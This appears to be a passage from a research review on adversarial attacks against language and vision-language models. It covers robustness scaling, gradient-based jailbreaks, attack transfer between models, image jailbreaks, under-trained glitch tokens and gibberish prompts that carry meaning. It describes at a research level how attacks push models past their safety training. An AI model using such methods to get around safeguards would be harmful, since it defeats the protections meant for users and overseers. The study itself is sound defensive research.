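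Another explanation is that natural emails don't end in ten nonsense tokens, so a classifier can learn to discount strange endings without giving up any pattern it uses in ordinary text. Howe and colleagues found support for this when they trained classifiers against tokens at the end of a text and tested them with the tokens elsewhere. The larger classifiers kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but none reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. The training seems to have protected against tokens in a particular position more than it fixed whatever made them effective.

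A later study, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), found that robustness rose more clearly with size. It tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, which had to learn each task from examples in the prompt. Models with less than 70% accuracy on unmodified prompts had almost no robustness, so part of the trend reflects whether a model can do the task at all. Fine-tuning removes most of that difference in ability, which may be why Howe and colleagues saw a weaker trend.

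In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to make a chat model give answers that its safety training should prevent. A gradient-based attack took about 20 times as much computation on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion. For another attack, which uses much less computation, the increase was less than threefold. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation, and the number of steps would only need to have grown by about 40%. Making attacks require more computation helps a defender, but it doesn't mean that the larger model has fewer bugs.

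All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published a comparable measurement across different sizes of models released in 2026.

### Attacks that carry over between language models

Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between models can help to rule out quirks of a single training run, as it did for images. In an early test, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce particular two-token outputs and gave them to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 produced the identical output for 4% of them and the same first token for 50%. Some of that agreement may not come from the optimisation, because two models often continue unoptimised prompts in the same way too.

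More recent results vary widely. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an attack optimised on one open model worked on another in 15% of cases. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 380 pairs of open models and found that attacks carried over more predictably between models that represent ordinary prompts similarly.

The content of the attacks gives some clue to why they transfer. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found strings that people can't understand but that affect a model in much the same way as a natural prompt. These strings also work on other models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier work in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. These prompts may transfer because they contain ordinary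 words whose meaning every model has learned.

Some attacks clearly exploit patterns in the data. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short phrases that mislead a model when added to any text, and uses them to confirm that models exploit biases in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the people who wrote the sentences often used "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. The word then predicts "contradiction" in new sentences by the same writers, and an attacker can insert it where it doesn't change the right answer. The word is a useful non-robust feature, so relying on it isn't overfitting.

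Still, the transfer of attacks between large language models is weaker evidence against overfitting than transfer between image models. The best evidence for images came from models with separate training sets, but nearly all large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Two of them may have memorised the same repeated passages, and an attack that exploits this memorisation could fool both.

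### Images that fool only one model

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In the common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Since attacks transfer between image classifiers and sometimes between language models, we might expect adversarial images to transfer between vision-language models too.

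Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests and found almost no transfer across more than 40 models. Every image worked on the model it was optimised for, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

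Only models nearly identical to the attacked one shared its weakness. Another AI model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the score reached about 87.5% on the attacked model. On models that had started from the same weights but had trained on additional data, it rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one epoch of training and tried the image on the same model after three, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

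Taken alone, these results suggest bugs specific to one set of weights, but not overfitting in particular. The attack mostly stopped working after two more passes over the same data, which should have reinforced whatever the model had memorised.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have had too much freedom. The image had 786,432 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows nearly 10^2,000,000 images. Twenty tokens from a large vocabulary allow only around 10^100 combinations. With so many images to choose from, the search may find one that works through a model's quirks before it finds one that exploits something the models share. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. Most of these images also aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attacks weren't designed to find small changes to a natural picture.

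Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is a vector of weights. The second rotates the representation and rotates the weights to match, so the output is unchanged. Any attack on the input x therefore works equally well on both. But if an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal representation, the outputs change by

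$$w\cdot\delta\quad\text{in the first network,}\qquad w\cdot Q\delta\quad\text{in the second}$$

where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has an effect on the second that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H of the original effect. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.6%.

They view text as the natural input of a vision-language model, and an image as more like a change to the model's internal representation. To test this, they created text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language model. They also trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Image perturbations transferred between these networks, but perturbations of their internal layers mostly did not.

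Two models that gave the same answers for every possible image would share every successful image attack. Attacks generally failed to transfer between the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so those models must respond differently to the attack images, however much they agree on ordinary photographs. This fits the definition of a bug if an attack's pixel pattern works on one model only because of how that model's connector happens to translate it. The connector's random starting weights could produce such a bug without any memorised training data. Consistent with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between two versions of a model whose connectors had effectively started from different weights.

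Whether an attack transfers between models may also depend on the kind of attack. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested perturbations designed to work on any image. They transferred better between four vision-language models than between three datasets, probably because the datasets contain different kinds of images. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes small L∞ perturbations that make one image resemble another to several vision encoders at once, so that the effect carries over to unseen models. Attacks that change how a model interprets an image may transfer more easily than attacks that use an image to override its safety training.

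### Tokens that training hardly touches

Language models also have a clear bug that is almost the opposite of overfitting: some tokens get too little training. Developers usually build the list of tokens from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username that is common in the first collection can get its own token but hardly ever appear in the second. Such under-trained tokens, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can make a model produce false or garbled text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a search for them.

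Each token has an input vector that represents it in the model. In many models, training updates this vector only when the token appears, except for weight decay, which shrinks it. An unusually short vector therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in training. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead measured how similar a token's vector was to those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat the token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

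In OLMo, a model with public training data, these signs closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, and the number depends on how well the token list matches the training text:

| Model | Token list | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training collection | 10 |
| OLMo 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 |
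| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 |

Training never corrects the weights for such a token, just as it never corrects the weights for the pixel that is black in every training image. More training text helps only if it contains the token, and removing the token from the list barely affects the model's performance.

Under-trained tokens can't account for most of the attacks described above. Howe and colleagues fooled their classifiers with an attack that uses only tokens to which a small language model assigns a high probability, which practically excludes under-trained ones.

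### Does adversarial text work through useful features?

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that nonsense phrases work as attacks because the model processes them as meaningful text. The phrases that made GPT-2 produce offensive text lay close to sentences with a similar meaning in the model's representation space. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the closeness doesn't prove it.

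Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested something similar on a larger scale. They searched for strings that look like gibberish to people but from which two small models could reconstruct an ordinary passage. They then gave the strings to five other models and asked them questions about the passage. The search started from the passage's words, shuffled and mixed with extra symbols, so these shuffled words are the right baseline.

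| Text given to the five other models | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The optimised strings therefore contain information, beyond the scattered keywords, that other models can use. Quirks of the two original models seem unlikely to explain this.

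Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as such strings, with the original answers. These models did about as well as models fine-tuned on shortened versions of the natural instructions, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons. The result resembles the relabelling experiment on images, but the controls raise the possibility that the model learned mainly from the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.9% after fine-tuning on the strings, 56.9% with random tokens in place of the instructions, 60.4% with no instructions and 53.0% with natural ones.

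More importantly, these strings lead models to the right answer, whereas adversarial examples lead them to a wrong one. The strings show that a model can find meaning in text that people can't read, but not that attacks usually work this way. A closer equivalent of the relabelling experiment would be to train a new model on attacked texts with the wrong labels and test it on ordinary texts. No such study seems to exist for large language models, and no study seems to have measured how much of their vulnerability comes from overfitting.

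Researchers could start with the method that Crawford and colleagues used to separate bugs from features in images. They could fine-tune several copies of a classifier from different random seeds and count how many attacks on one copy also fool the others. The copies would have to come from separately pre-trained models and use separate fine-tuning examples, so that they don't all share the same bugs.
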